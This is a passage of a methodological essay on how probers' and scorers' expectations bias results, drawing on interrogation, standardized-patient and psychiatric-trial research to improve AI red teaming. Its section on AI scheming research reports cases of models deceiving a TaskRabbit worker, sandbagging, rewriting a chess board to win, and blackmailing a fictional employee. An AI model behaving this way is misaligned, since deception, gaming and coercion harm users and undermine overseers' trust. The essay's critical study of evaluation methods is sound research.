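When participants had decided for themselves whether to apprehend a suspect, officers trusted apprehended suspects 0.83 points less than those not apprehended, and students trusted them 1.02 points less. When a colleague had made the decision, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.26. Officers still wrote more guilt-presuming questions when a colleague had apprehended the suspect than when the colleague had not. In red teaming, a manager's warning may therefore mainly change how people probe a model, while their own verdict may also change how they score it.

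The 0.83 points may not reflect anchoring, because officers chose whom to apprehend. An officer who found a suspect's story unconvincing would tend both to apprehend the suspect and to distrust the denial, even if making the decision had no effect. Lidén and colleagues checked whether officers had apprehended the suspects in the more incriminating cases and found no sign of it. But that check compares cases, and two officers can read the same case differently. The same problem arises whenever a prober's prediction matches their later score. The prediction may have shifted the score toward it, or both may reflect the same person's idea of what counts as harm. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to give probers a randomly chosen first number.

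Knowing about the risk of bias doesn't seem to help much. About half of the officers guessed that the study was about objectivity or bias, and their guesses made no significant difference to their questions or ratings.

In a police lineup, an officer who knows which person is the suspect can nudge the witness ("take another look at number three") or record a hesitant "maybe three" as a firm identification. Having an officer who doesn't know run the lineup guards against both errors. A recording lets others catch the misreported answer but cannot undo the nudge. Misreporting is easier to catch in AI testing, because a chat log preserves the model's exact words and only the prober's label can be wrong. Testers lose this advantage if they report a summary without the log.

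### From Clever Hans to AI scheming

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans amazed German crowds by tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could no longer answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been responding to small involuntary cues from questioners who knew when he should stop. Anyone could count the taps, so the scoring was not at fault.

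According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), researchers who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s made the same mistake. They recorded impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe's "water bird" for a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers. When he reviewed the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. He could see this because the videos showed the trainers as well as Nim, and he was studying the behaviour of both.

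Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research on AI "scheming" was repeating these mistakes. By scheming they mean a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They object that researchers relied on anecdotes, often ran no control condition, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described results in exaggerated terms. They say they want better evidence because the risk may be serious, and they do not argue that scheming is impossible.

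Several of the examples that Summerfield and colleagues discuss involve researchers steering the model. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model that simply follows instructions would have done the same, so the test could not show anything worse.

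In another example, researchers reported that models playing chess against a strong program often "hacked" the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports the claim. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A bad move would look the same, so a scorer who expects cheating can mistake incompetence for it.

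A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers agreed with much of this in a reply. The researcher accepted that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave, because it is trivially easy to get almost any behaviour by instructing a model to produce it. However, the researcher argued that controls matter less in red teaming, where the aim is to find a counterexample to a claim such as "the model always follows its specification". The researcher also defended words like "pretending" as the clearest way to describe what models do, and denied that the artificial set-up had been hidden in a study of models blackmailing a fictional employee.

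Both sides accept that one staged failure cannot establish a rate, so they are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. The TaskRabbit story still somewhat weakens the defence of red teaming, because the prompts and transcript were not public and readers could not check how much the researcher had contributed. A later post, *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, argues that errors in automated measures of scheming do not average out, and that people find them only by reading the transcripts.

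### What changes when the suspect is a language model

Two of these effects have appeared in more than one experiment: people who expect guilt ask more loaded questions, and neutral listeners then think the suspect sounds guiltier. How large either effect would be with a language model is unknown, because part of the mechanism is missing. A model that receives only text cannot detect an involuntary movement or an impatient tone, and the anxiety that makes an innocent student stammer has no obvious counterpart. But the model does receive the wording, and Hill and colleagues' study suggests that wording alone can have a large effect. A prober can also send far more follow-up messages than a student interrogator could fit into one session.

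The findings on confessions apply to only some tests of AI models. A mock suspect's confession is only evidence of whether the suspect took the money, whereas a model that writes a working poison recipe has failed the test by doing so. The experiments are much closer to tests in which a prober presses a model to admit that it has a hidden goal. Such an admission could be as false as an innocent student's confession, and there is usually no independent record to check it against.

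Pfungst's remedy also needs some adapting. His questioners didn't need to know the right answer, whereas red teamers have to know what a failure looks like to look for one. But they don't need to know which model they are testing, or which of two models their colleagues expect to fail.

The mock-theft design would work for AI models with little change. An experimenter could give all the probers the same model, tell half of them that it is unsafe and the other half that it is safe, and have people who don't know what the probers were told score all the transcripts. Any difference between the two halves in those scores, beyond chance, would come from how the probers steered the model. If the probers also scored their own transcripts, any further difference would come from how they judged the replies.

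## Standardized patients who play the case and fill in the checklist

The interrogators in the mock-theft experiment were psychology students who had to reach one broad verdict, guilty or innocent. Medical schools also let one person conduct an exam conversation and then score it, but they train that person first and often ask for dozens of narrow judgements instead. This person, the standardized patient, plays the case and corresponds to the prober, while the student corresponds to the AI model.

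Standardized patients have both played the case and assessed the student since the 1960s. *The Effect of improvisations and Observations on Standardized Patient Encounters* (Newlin-Canzone, 2011) traces the method to the neurologist Howard Barrows, who had noticed how much time a colleague spent watching every student examine a patient. In an exam that Barrows ran, a real patient faked symptoms to confuse a student who had been rude, and Barrows realized that healthy people could learn to do the same. He taught a model to portray a paraplegic woman and taught her enough about neurological examinations to report on how well each student had carried one out, a task that took little extra effort because she was already in the room.

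### How an encounter works

Students usually rotate through a series of rooms, called stations, and spend about ten minutes in each. The patient opens with a scripted complaint, holds some facts back until the student asks, and improvises when a question goes beyond the script. Once the student leaves, the patient has a few minutes to fill in a form.

The form may contain checklist items, global ratings or both. For a checklist item, the patient marks whether the student did something specific, such as asking about alcohol. For a global rating, the patient makes an overall judgement on a scale, such as how well the student conducted the interview. Red teams face the same choice between asking "does the reply name a chemical that would work?" and "how harmful is the reply, from 0 to 4?"

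### What patients miss while performing

Newlin-Canzone tested how much standardized patients fail to notice because they are acting. Twenty standardized patients at a medical school in Virginia each went through four short encounters. They played the patient in two and watched a video of someone else playing the patient in the other two. An actor played the student, and at scripted moments he crossed his arms, shook his foot, blinked too much and so on. After each encounter, the participants picked from a list the behaviours they had noticed and rated the student's communication on six scales.

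Standardized patients identified 54% of the student's nonverbal behaviours when they only watched and 24% when they performed. When they had to improvise an answer, they missed nearly everything the student did while they were doing so, including obvious things like crossing his arms. Those who had done hundreds of encounters did no better than newer ones.

Patients' overall ratings of the student's communication, however, did not differ significantly between performing and watching (p = 0.12). With 20 participants, this is weak evidence that performing has no effect on ratings. But a medical school that compared only the two sets of ratings could fail to learn that its patients had missed three quarters of the behaviour in front of them.

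Newlin-Canzone's explanation is that patients switch quickly between performing and observing. One participant described "mentally flagging" the moments that mattered for the form. If so, the patients may have mostly missed details they didn't need for the form, since a student can blink a lot and still communicate well. A less comfortable explanation is that the patients rated a general impression in both conditions, so the extra detail they saw on video made no difference. Their ratings of the videos did not correlate with an expert's ratings of the same videos (r = −0.19), which fits this second explanation somewhat better. However, the expert may not have been a good standard. The encounters were much shorter than the 15 to 20 minutes the scales were designed for, and the actor couldn't depart from his script to follow up on what a patient said. One scorer could reasonably treat that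 as terrible communication and another could ignore it.

Taking part did change the ratings in a companion experiment, in which 36 undergraduates played job applicants. They gave the interviewer an average of 25.5 points after being interviewed and 22.1 after watching a video of someone else's interview. They also noticed less when they took part. So untrained people may give higher ratings to someone they have just talked with, although the experiment doesn't show whether the students were being kind or had missed the interviewer's bad habits.

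A chat with an AI model has no body language to observe, and a red teamer can reread what the model wrote. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much of a transcript a prober would miss. The effect of improvising is more worrying, because red teamers improvise almost everything they write. It should matter most when a prober tests a voice model or scores a long conversation without rereading it.

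### Checking the checklist against a recording

Patients look much more accurate in Luck and Peabody (2002), *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*. The researchers trained professional actors in five sessions each and sent them into four California clinics as ordinary patients, carrying a recorder disguised as a pen. The physicians had agreed to see such patients but did not know when they would come. Right after the visit, the actor marked 35 to 45 items as done or not done, such as whether the physician had asked about previous episodes of breathlessness. Someone trained to extract data from medical records then scored a transcript of the visit using the same criteria.

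The actors and the independent scorer agreed on 91% of the 1,258 items across 40 visits, with a kappa of 0.81. Measured against the recording, the actors credited 95% of the things physicians had done (sensitivity) and withheld credit for 85% of the things they had not done (specificity). In about two thirds of the disagreements, the actor had credited an item and the scorer of the transcript had not.

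Luck and Peabody attribute this tendency to having instructed the actors to give the physician the benefit of the doubt. Some of the apparent errors may also have come from unclear speech on the recordings. The comparison covered only what the microphone could pick up, which left out 287 physical examination items that an actor could see or feel. It therefore did not test the kind of observation that Newlin-Canzone's patients found hardest.

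These error rates had little effect on the physicians' totals. The published figures imply that the physicians had done about 60% of the items. By the formula in the worked example above, the actors would have credited them with 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 63%, only three points too high. But the same error rates would greatly inflate the reported rate of a rare behaviour. If a model fails in 5% of conversations, a prober with these error rates would report 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 19%, nearly four times the true rate. A red team therefore can't assume from a 91% agreement rate that its reported failure rate is accurate, unless failures are about as common in its tests as good practice was in those clinics.

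### When factual items go wrong

Wollney, Vasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, give good reason to doubt that patients are reliable about facts and unreliable only about impressions. They studied 93 first-year interns at the University of Florida who explained discharge instructions to a Spanish-speaking patient through a telephone interpreter. The patients scored 30 items from memory straight after each encounter, and two trained observers later scored the videos on the same items. The patients gave significantly more credit on about 20 items, and the observers gave more on one.

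| Did the intern… | Patients: yes | Observers: yes |
|---|---|---|
| tell her to keep using the nicotine patch? | 67% | 16% |
| tell her not to start smoking again? | 72% | 24% |
| explain that they were an intern or resident? | 76% | 39% |
| summarize the discussion? | 41% | 15% |
| tell her not to take acetaminophen with her painkiller? | 16% | 15% |
| keep eye contact while using the phone? | 75% | 86% |

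The first two rows concern plain facts, and the gaps are around 50 points. Wollney and colleagues point out that the patients had taken part and scored from memory, while the observers had done neither. The gap could come from the role, the memory or both. It could also come from different standards, since a patient might count a passing mention of the patch that an observer thought too vague. The two observers reached a kappa of 0.73 on a shared subset, so they were applying broadly the same standard, though it may not have been the right one.

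It isn't clear why these patients did so much worse than the actors in California, but repetition is one plausible reason. The Florida patients went through the same case eight to ten times a day for a week, and later in the week it must have been hard to remember which intern had mentioned the nicotine patch. Red teamers who run the same attack on one model after another face the same problem if they score from memory instead of checking the log.

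### Scoring during the conversation

If memory is the problem, patients might do better by scoring as they go. Turner, Scerbo and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Standardized Patient Encounters Periodic Versus Postencounter Evaluation of Nontechnical Clinical Performance*. In the study, 49 standardized patients watched the same video, nearly 20 minutes long, of a physician interviewing a patient. About half filled in their checklists after each of the video's three parts, and the others waited until the end.

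Pausing helped most with nonverbal behaviour. Across the interview's three parts, participants who paused correctly identified a total of about 11.3 of the 21 nonverbal behaviours, compared with 7.7 for those who waited. Pausing helped less with what the physician said, about 12.0 against 10.1 out of 18, and that advantage came mostly from the middle of the interview, where participants who paused caught 4.0 of the six verbal items and those who waited caught 2.8. Turner and colleagues had expected this because people tend to remember the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle.

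The test was somewhat unfair to the participants who waited. They had to remember which part of the interview each behaviour belonged to, whereas those who paused had only just watched that part. Someone who remembered a yawn but put it in the wrong part would presumably have lost credit. Participants who paused also reported fewer things that hadn't happened, but only for verbal items in the first part (2.8 against 4.2).

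All of Turner and colleagues' participants were watching a video rather than performing, so the experiment does not show whether pausing would help a patient who is also improvising. A conversation is also harder to pause than a video. A red teamer can pause for as long as they like between messages, so scoring during the test is more practical for them than for a patient. But a verdict recorded halfway through may anchor the final score and shape what the prober asks next. The participants could not influence the rest of the video, so the results don't show how that feedback might help or harm a test.

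### Patients compared with physicians

Many medical schools would like standardized patients to replace physicians as examiners, because physicians are expensive and busy. *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues, 2006) compared the two in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), an exam with stations. At first, the results appear to show that patients can't replace physicians. The patients gave 52 Canadian students an average of 90.4%, while the physicians gave them 82.2%. Students who scored higher with physicians also did better on a later written exam, but patients' scores did not predict the written result.

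However, the patients and physicians scored different stations. Physicians scored six, including the heart and respiratory examinations, and patients scored two, the knee and the spleen. Perhaps the knee is easier to examine. McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they still think the patients' limited medical knowledge is the most likely reason for the difference. They argue that kindness alone would raise everyone's score without changing the ranking, so the scores would still predict the written exam.

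That reasoning holds only if patients are equally kind to everyone and their scores are equally precise. An average of two stations is much noisier than an average of six, and noise alone weakens a correlation. The patients' scores had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, against 3.7. The study can't show whether the patients' scores predicted poorly because the patients didn't understand knee examinations or because those two stations would have been a poor predictor whoever scored them.

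Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring consistency of standard patients and examiners*, avoided this problem by having a patient and a dental examiner score the same residents at the same station. Across 146 residents in Nanjing, the patients were slightly harsher, giving an average of 90.45 points compared with the examiners' 91.53. They didn't show the eight-point generosity found in the Canadian exam. But the two studies also differ in country, subject and training, so this doesn't prove that the stations caused the Canadian gap.

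The intraclass correlation between patients and examiners in Nanjing was 0.718 for the total score, 0.86 for advice on hygiene and further treatment, and only 0.39 for taking care not to hurt the patient. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on such items partly to what the patient alone could feel. Their patients complained of rough handling and of residents who never looked at them, which an examiner watching from across the room could easily overlook. The patient is surely the better judge of pain. But the correlation was also only 0.41 for finishing the examination properly, even though anyone could see whether a resident took off their gloves and washed their hands. Nearly everyone scored 9 or 10 on this item, so small disagreements were enough to produce a low correlation.

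Physicians don't always score more consistently than standardized patients. Jae, Kreiter and colleagues (2006), in *An experimental comparison of rater performance on an SP-based clinical skills exam*, compared patients who scored students live with experts who scored recordings. The patients were as reliable as the experts on checklists and more reliable on global ratings. The experts were more reliable with checklists than with global ratings, and training them through group discussion made no significant difference. Reliability here means consistency, so the patients could still all share the same error. The experiment does show that an outside expert using a vague scale isn't necessarily a better scorer than the person who had the conversation.

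Experience of playing the case may make someone a more reliable scorer. In the study by Dickter and colleagues described earlier, the estimated reliability of a single scorer was 0.74 for the actors and 0.40 for the other observers, although both groups had similar training. The actors were not performing while they scored, and for most of the ratings someone else had played the patient. But the actors had also had far more practice at scoring this simulation. Between them, they had already scored over 150 encounters and discussed their ratings afterwards, so their advantage may come from that practice and not from acting. Either way, the result gives a red team a reason to have its experienced probers score each other's conversations.

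### Confident students and insecure ones

Nearly all of these studies compare two scorers without knowing the right score. Sending in a fake student can avoid this problem. Worth-Dickstein, Pangaro and colleagues (2005), in *Use of "standardized examinees" to screen for standardized-patient scoring bias*, trained eight people to fail six cases in a prototype clinical exam. Four acted confident and four acted insecure. The acting worked, since seven lay reviewers rated the two groups very differently on manner. The patients did not notice that the students were fake, and their checklist scores for the two groups did not differ.

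This is direct evidence that a checklist can keep a strong first impression out of the score, but with only eight fake students, a modest bias could have gone undetected. The experiment also varied only the student's manner. Nobody told the patients that a particular student was weak, so it did not test whether a scorer's prior belief about a student affects the score.

A later project, *Standardized examinees*, developed the idea for surgical exams. Its scripts specify whether the fake student gives each answer on the checklist, and even whether they hesitate first. The researchers can then compare an examiner's marks with the script. The same approach would work in red teaming. A project could slip in some conversations with a scripted model, where the number of real failures is known in advance, and see how many each prober reports. The scripted replies would have to sound natural whatever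 the prober wrote, so this would be easier with short tests than with long improvised attacks.

### When the patients play the case differently

A patient can distort the result by changing the test as well as by scoring it wrongly. For example, she might mention her medication in the first minute when she was supposed to mention it only if the student asked. As with steering in red teaming, re-scoring the recording cannot fix this, because the student never faced the harder test.

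Tamblyn (1989), in *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, checked how closely patients kept to their cases in 839 encounters at two universities, one in Canada and one in the United States. Only 13 of 89 patients were fully accurate, but most were fairly close, and the average accuracy in the second year of the exam was 93%. They were least accurate at portraying physical findings, at 79%. In the first year, even two patients who had learned the same case from the same trainer differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points in accuracy, about as much as patients from different universities.

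Students scored slightly lower when the patient portrayed the case more accurately. Each additional percentage point of accuracy went with a drop of 0.1 to 0.3 points in the student's score, so an accuracy gap of 6.2 points between two patients would correspond to a score difference of at most about two points. Tamblyn doubts that this matters in practice. The cause is unclear because the patients who portrayed the cases also rated students on their interpersonal skills and on how well they gathered information, so the effects of probing and scoring can't be separated. She warns that this may bias estimates of how portrayal and performance are related. Inaccurate patients may have made the cases easier, or patients who stuck carefully to the script may also have been careful about giving credit.

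Scoring was at least as inconsistent as portrayal. When Tamblyn had standardized patients score encounters independently, with the students' performance held constant, their overall agreement was only 0.41, and some consistently gave higher scores than others.

*Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014) shows how much portrayals of the same case can differ. The researchers filmed an exam for foreign-trained doctors who wanted to practise in Alberta. In one station, six women at two sites played a patient with severe abdominal pain, each in six filmed encounters. One of them volunteered details of her main complaint in all six, and the other five never did. She was also the only one who consistently made her abdomen look swollen, as the script required. So the doctors who examined her got more information with less effort than the others did.

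These patients had scripts, trainers and previous exam experience, and they still gave different tests when trying to behave identically. Most red teamers have much more freedom, so two probers with a goal and a blank text box will probably differ a good deal more.

### What a detailed checklist protects against

A checklist mainly narrows the question. A patient judging whether a student was "good" has to decide what counts as good, how much each thing matters and where to draw the line, and a student's confident manner can influence each decision. Recording whether the student mentioned fever takes much less judgment, so the patient has less room to anchor on a first impression or apply personal standards. This fits the results with confident and insecure students and the experts' better reliability with checklists. A red team could get the same protection by replacing "was the attack successful?"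 with several items, such as whether the reply gives a specific quantity or names a real person.

Even with precise factual items, the Florida patients credited advice that observers could not find on the video. A checklist can also divide the patient's attention further, since the patient has to watch for 30 things while playing the part. Wollney and colleagues suggest shorter forms for this reason. In a text chat, the better remedy is to have the scorer copy out the sentence that justifies each "yes", because a prober who has misremembered the reply will find nothing to copy.

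A checklist also misses anything its writers didn't think of. A physician who asks every question on the list while making the patient feel stupid will get full marks, and so will a model that avoids every listed harm but commits an unlisted one. Global ratings can pick up such cases, and Jae and colleagues' patients gave reliable ones, so it makes sense to keep an overall judgement alongside the checklist, as long as nobody lets it quietly decide how doubtful items are scored.

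### Why the direction of the error may not carry over

The patients' errors usually favoured the person they were testing. The clearest exception was in Nanjing. Unlike examiners, red teamers often have a stake in seeing the model fail, so we can't infer from these errors that they will be too lenient with models.

Another reason, unrelated to motives, is that "yes" is good for the student on most medical checklists, while in red teaming it usually means that the model failed. A patient who ticks the box for smoking advice without remembering it clearly might be acting out of kindness, assuming that the intern gave the advice because interns usually do, or leaning toward "yes" when unsure. All three raise the score, so the medical studies can't separate them. In red teaming, kindness would lower the failure rate, but a habit of answering "yes" would raise it, as would assuming that the model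 did what the prober expected.

The California actors had explicit instructions for scoring doubtful items, so their bias doesn't show how they would have scored without them. It does suggest that a written rule for doubtful cases may determine the direction of scoring errors, and red teams can choose their own rule.

A red team could also test its probers directly. It could word half the items so that "yes" counts against the model ("the reply gives working steps") and the other half so that "yes" counts in its favour ("the reply warns the user about the danger"), then check both halves against the transcripts. A prober who wrongly answers "yes" on both halves has a habit of saying yes, which better wording can balance out. Rewording will not help if the prober's errors go against the model on both halves, because the prober is then biased against the model.

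## Clinical interviews and speaking tests scored a second time

A standardized patient usually gains nothing by scoring one student higher than another. Antidepressant trials are a closer parallel to red teaming, because the person who interviews a patient often works for a clinic that gains from a high score.

### Scoring a patient for entry to a trial

An antidepressant trial usually compares a drug with a placebo. Staff at each clinic, called site raters, interview patients at regular visits and rate their depression on a standard scale. The 17-item Hamilton scale, for example, covers symptoms such as low mood, guilt and poor sleep, and totals run from 0 to 52. Patients must score above a minimum to enter the trial, and the sponsor usually pays the clinic for each patient enrolled. The same person therefore asks the questions, scores the answers and has a stake in the total.

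According to *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry*, site raters may inflate the scores of patients who would otherwise fall just below the minimum for entering a trial, deliberately or not. Suppose a patient's real score is 15 throughout, the minimum is 18, and the site rater records 19. Eight weeks later, when the score no longer affects eligibility, the rater records 15. The trial data then include a false four-point improvement.

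Inflation affects the drug and placebo groups equally, so it roughly cancels out of the difference between them. But it also lets mildly ill patients into the trial, and they have less room to improve on the drug, so a real effect is harder to detect.

A company that red-teams a model, patches it and tests it again could make the same mistake. If a failure has to look serious before anyone fixes it, the first severity scores may be too high. Part of the apparent improvement would then come from scoring the second test more accurately.

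Some sponsors have tried to remove the rater's stake in the result by using central raters, who work away from the clinic and interview patients by telephone or video. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* notes that a trial with 30 sites might need 60 to 75 local raters but only 8 to 10 central ones, who are easier to train to a common standard.

### When a central rater repeats the interview

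In *Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010), patients at two centres each saw a site rater and a central rater at the start of the trial, a week later and at the end. The central raters interviewed patients by video, and neither rater knew the other's score. Patients could enter the trial only if the site rater scored them above 17 on the Hamilton scale.

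Central raters gave scores below 17 to 35% of the patients whom site raters had scored above 17 at the start. Patients on placebo improved by an average of 7.52 points according to the site raters, but 3.18 according to the central raters. The site raters' scores fell by more than half for 28% of the placebo patients, and the central raters' scores did so for 14%. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly at the end, so most of the 4.34-point gap in improvement probably came from differences in the starting scores.

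Chance could produce much of the 35%, so it is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks. Patients got in because of their site score, so regression to the mean would lower their central scores even if all the raters were equally strict. If the two raters' scores correlate at 0.6 and half of all applicants score above the threshold, about 30% of those who passed with one rater would fail with the other. The gap in points is harder to explain by chance. If applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 6, the same assumptions would put the admitted patients' central average only about two points below their site average.

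The timing also suggests that chance was not the only cause. Site scores were still significantly higher a week after entry, when patients no longer had to qualify. If chance alone had caused the gap at entry, the gap should have mostly disappeared by then. Anchoring could explain why it lasted, since a site rater who gave a patient 19 one week may hesitate to give 13 the next. Patients may also have described their symptoms more fully in person than by video, although that wouldn't explain why the gap had disappeared by the end.

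Among patients whom both raters judged eligible, Kobak and colleagues found no significant difference between the two raters' scores. This counts against site raters having scored everyone too high. The result is consistent with site raters inflating borderline patients' scores, but also with chance, because two equally strict raters would give the same average score to patients who had to qualify with both.

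### When an outsider scores the recording

Targum and Catania (2019), in *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder*, studied a different check, which doesn't require a second interview. In five trials, site raters scored patients on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, which has ten items worth up to six points each. They recorded their interviews with a pen that also copied their handwritten notes. Outside raters then used the recordings and notes to score the patients on the same scale. The notes contained no scores, and the outside raters did not know the clinic, which visit it was or the site rater's score.

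| Visit | Interviews | Site average | Outside average | Intraclass correlation | More than 6 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 296 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 0.749 | 11.5% |
| Baseline | 1,108 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 0.833 | 6.8% |
| During treatment | 2,049 | 21.6 | 21.4 | 0.952 | 6.3% |
| End | 283 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 0.966 | 4.2% |
| All | 3,736 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 0.947 | 6.7% |

Site scores were 0.96 points higher than outsiders' scores at screening, when they affected whether a patient could enter the study. The gap was much smaller at every later visit. Outsiders scored both the baseline and the final interview for 215 patients. For 196 of them, the outsiders' scores and the site's scores led to the same conclusion about whether the patient had responded to treatment.

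The intraclass correlation was 0.947 across all visits but 0.749 at screening, mostly because the patients were more alike at screening. That lowers the correlation even if the raters disagree no more than usual. Site scores had a standard deviation of 5.0 points at screening and 10.8 across all visits. The published figures imply that the difference between the two raters' scores had a standard deviation of about 3.7 points at screening and 3.5 overall. Large disagreements were somewhat more common at screening, but the raters' agreement was only slightly worse than it was overall, despite the much lower correlation.

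Site raters also gave more extreme scores than the outsiders did. Site scores of 40 or more averaged 2.75 points above the outside scores, while those from 10 to 19 averaged 0.84 below. Targum and Catania suggest that a live interview may convey some nuance that a recording doesn't. But they grouped the interviews by the site's own score, so regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. That would produce a gap of about half a point for scores ten points above or below the average, and the actual gaps there were about 0.8. The gap for the highest scores seems too large for this explanation alone. Some of the interviews with those scores were very short. Among screening interviews with scores of at least 40, the site and outside scores differed by more than six points in 5 of the 10 that lasted 12 minutes or less, compared with 9 of the 52 longer ones.

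*A structured interview guide for global impressions* reports similarly close agreement on a simpler rating of overall severity. Two site raters' scores for 71 patients averaged 4.27 and 4.17, and a blinded outside rater's scores averaged 4.15.

These figures may make site raters in general look better than they are. Targum and Catania's raters knew that outsiders would check their interviews, and the trials coached those whose scores were often out of line and removed three who didn't improve. The outsiders also weren't fully independent, because they had the site rater's notes. If a site rater had written that the patient looked exhausted, the outsider would probably have taken that into account.

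### How much of the gap comes from the interview

The apparent improvement on placebo fell by more than four points when central raters ran their own interviews, but screening scores fell by less than one point when outsiders scored the site's recordings. This suggests that most of the inflation happens while the site rater is asking questions. A rater who needs two more points might ask, "And you're still waking up too early, aren't you?" If the patient agrees, both the site rater and an outsider listening to the recording will add the points, so re-scoring couldn't reveal the steering.

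But the two results come from different trials that used different scales, and only one set of site raters is known to have worked under that kind of surveillance. Repeating an interview also adds chance variation that re-scoring doesn't. The patient may be tired the second time, or may leave out a symptom they have just described to someone else. This variation lowers the correlation between the scores, which increases regression to the mean. A new interview would therefore produce a larger gap than re-scoring even if no site rater asked a leading question.

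The researchers also had a stake in their findings. Kobak worked for MedAvante, a company that supplied central raters, and found that site scores could let the wrong patients into a trial. Targum and Catania worked for Bracket, which sold a service that checked site recordings, and concluded that such checks were useful.

A single trial could give a much clearer answer by collecting three scores for every applicant: the site rater's score, an outsider's score of the site recording, and an outsider's score from a new interview. It would need to include the applicants whom the site rejected, or regression to the mean would distort the comparison again. The gap between the site rater's and the outsider's scores of the same interview would measure differences in scoring. A gap between the outsiders' average scores for the two interviews would come from how the interviewers conducted them, or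 from changes in what patients said the second time.

### Trials in which outside raters did not help

Central rating is meant to make a drug's real effect easier to detect, but the evidence that it does so is weak. *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) describes a trial in which central raters both decided who could enter and measured the outcome. At each visit, a different rater assessed the patient by video without knowing how far into the trial the patient was. Their ratings showed no significant difference between placebo and escitalopram, an approved antidepressant. Patients on a new experimental drug did significantly worse than those on placebo.

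The central raters may have missed a real effect, but nobody can tell without site ratings for the same patients. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* reports that more than half of trials of approved antidepressants fail to distinguish the drug from placebo. This trial's failure to do so is therefore weak evidence that the central raters missed a real effect.

*A comparative analysis between site-based and centralized ratings and patient self-ratings* (Targum, Wedel and colleagues, 2013) is more informative because it reports a trial that used both kinds of rater. Site raters' scores showed a significant benefit of combined buspirone and melatonin over placebo (p = 0.030), but central raters' scores did not (p = 0.124, according to Khan and colleagues). These results are closer than they sound, since the p-values correspond to differences of about 2.2 and 1.5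 standard errors. It is also unclear which result is right. If side effects revealed who was taking the drug, the site raters' expectations could have produced the apparent benefit.

The patients in that trial also rated themselves. At baseline, they rated their depression as more severe than either group of raters did, and the difference from the central raters was significant. By the end, they rated themselves as significantly less depressed than either group did. Patients can have reasons to want a place in a trial, so part of the inflation may come from their answers. A site rater could record such answers accurately and still report too high a score. When Targum and colleagues applied a rule based on agreement between two sets of scores, the trial's drug effect grew and its placebo response shrank. This suggests that outside scores may be more useful as a check on site scores than as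 a replacement.

Khan and colleagues found that monitoring site raters might even make it harder to detect a drug's benefit. They compared four trials that one company had run at their own clinic, with the same site raters giving the scores. In two of the trials, the raters followed a scripted interview, recorded it, and received feedback from outsiders. In the other two, they used the traditional, looser interview. Patients on placebo improved by 11.5 points in the monitored trials and 5.4 in the others, while patients on a drug improved by about the same amount in both (13.5 and 13.7). The drugs showed a clear benefit over placebo only in the trials with looser interviews.

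The comparison was small, with 59 patients on placebo in total, and the trials differed in other ways. The monitored trials required a score of at least 30 to enter, compared with 26 in the others. A higher threshold excludes more patients, so it may itself have encouraged score inflation. Khan and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, but this can't separate real severity from inflation. They had also based their hypothesis on an earlier analysis that included the same four trials, so this was not an independent test.

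Still, the raters' comments suggest why monitoring could backfire. One said that knowing others would check the interview drew some of her attention away from the patient and toward the form and her own performance. Another thought that patients had begun to act for the recorder. Several patients waited until the tape was off before asking to talk freely. An AI model may not react to a reviewer in this way, but a prober could. If a red team reviews its probers' transcripts, the probers may start choosing attacks that look respectable to the reviewer, even if the reviewer never changes a score.

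Reducing a rater's incentive to bias scores may be simpler than monitoring the rater. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* reports success in using one scale to admit patients and another to measure the outcome, which gives a site rater less reason to inflate the outcome score. A red team could similarly base probers' bonuses on one measure and its published failure rate on another.

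### Diagnosing from a recording or from a new interview

*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) compares re-scoring and re-probing more directly, in psychiatric diagnosis. Interviewers used a structured interview to diagnose 339 psychiatric patients. For 49 of the interviews, a second clinician made diagnoses from an audio recording, and agreement between the two clinicians averaged a kappa of 0.80. For 218 patients, a different interviewer conducted a new interview, and the average kappa was 0.47.

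The patients probably changed little between interviews. Their own symptom reports were highly stable, and changes in those reports were unrelated to changes in diagnosis. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from the interviews or from how the clinicians judged them.

Recordings produce such high agreement partly because structured interviews let the interviewer skip the remaining questions about a disorder after deciding that the patient lacks a core symptom. If the interviewer decides that a patient's low mood didn't last long enough, the recording will contain little else about depression. A second clinician who disagrees then has almost nothing on which to base a different diagnosis. The first clinician's judgement therefore affects the second's even though the second never hears the verdict, much as interrogators' expectations affected the listeners in the mock-theft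 experiment. A red teamer who decides after two messages that a model is safe on some topic, and moves on, leaves the same kind of gap in the transcript.

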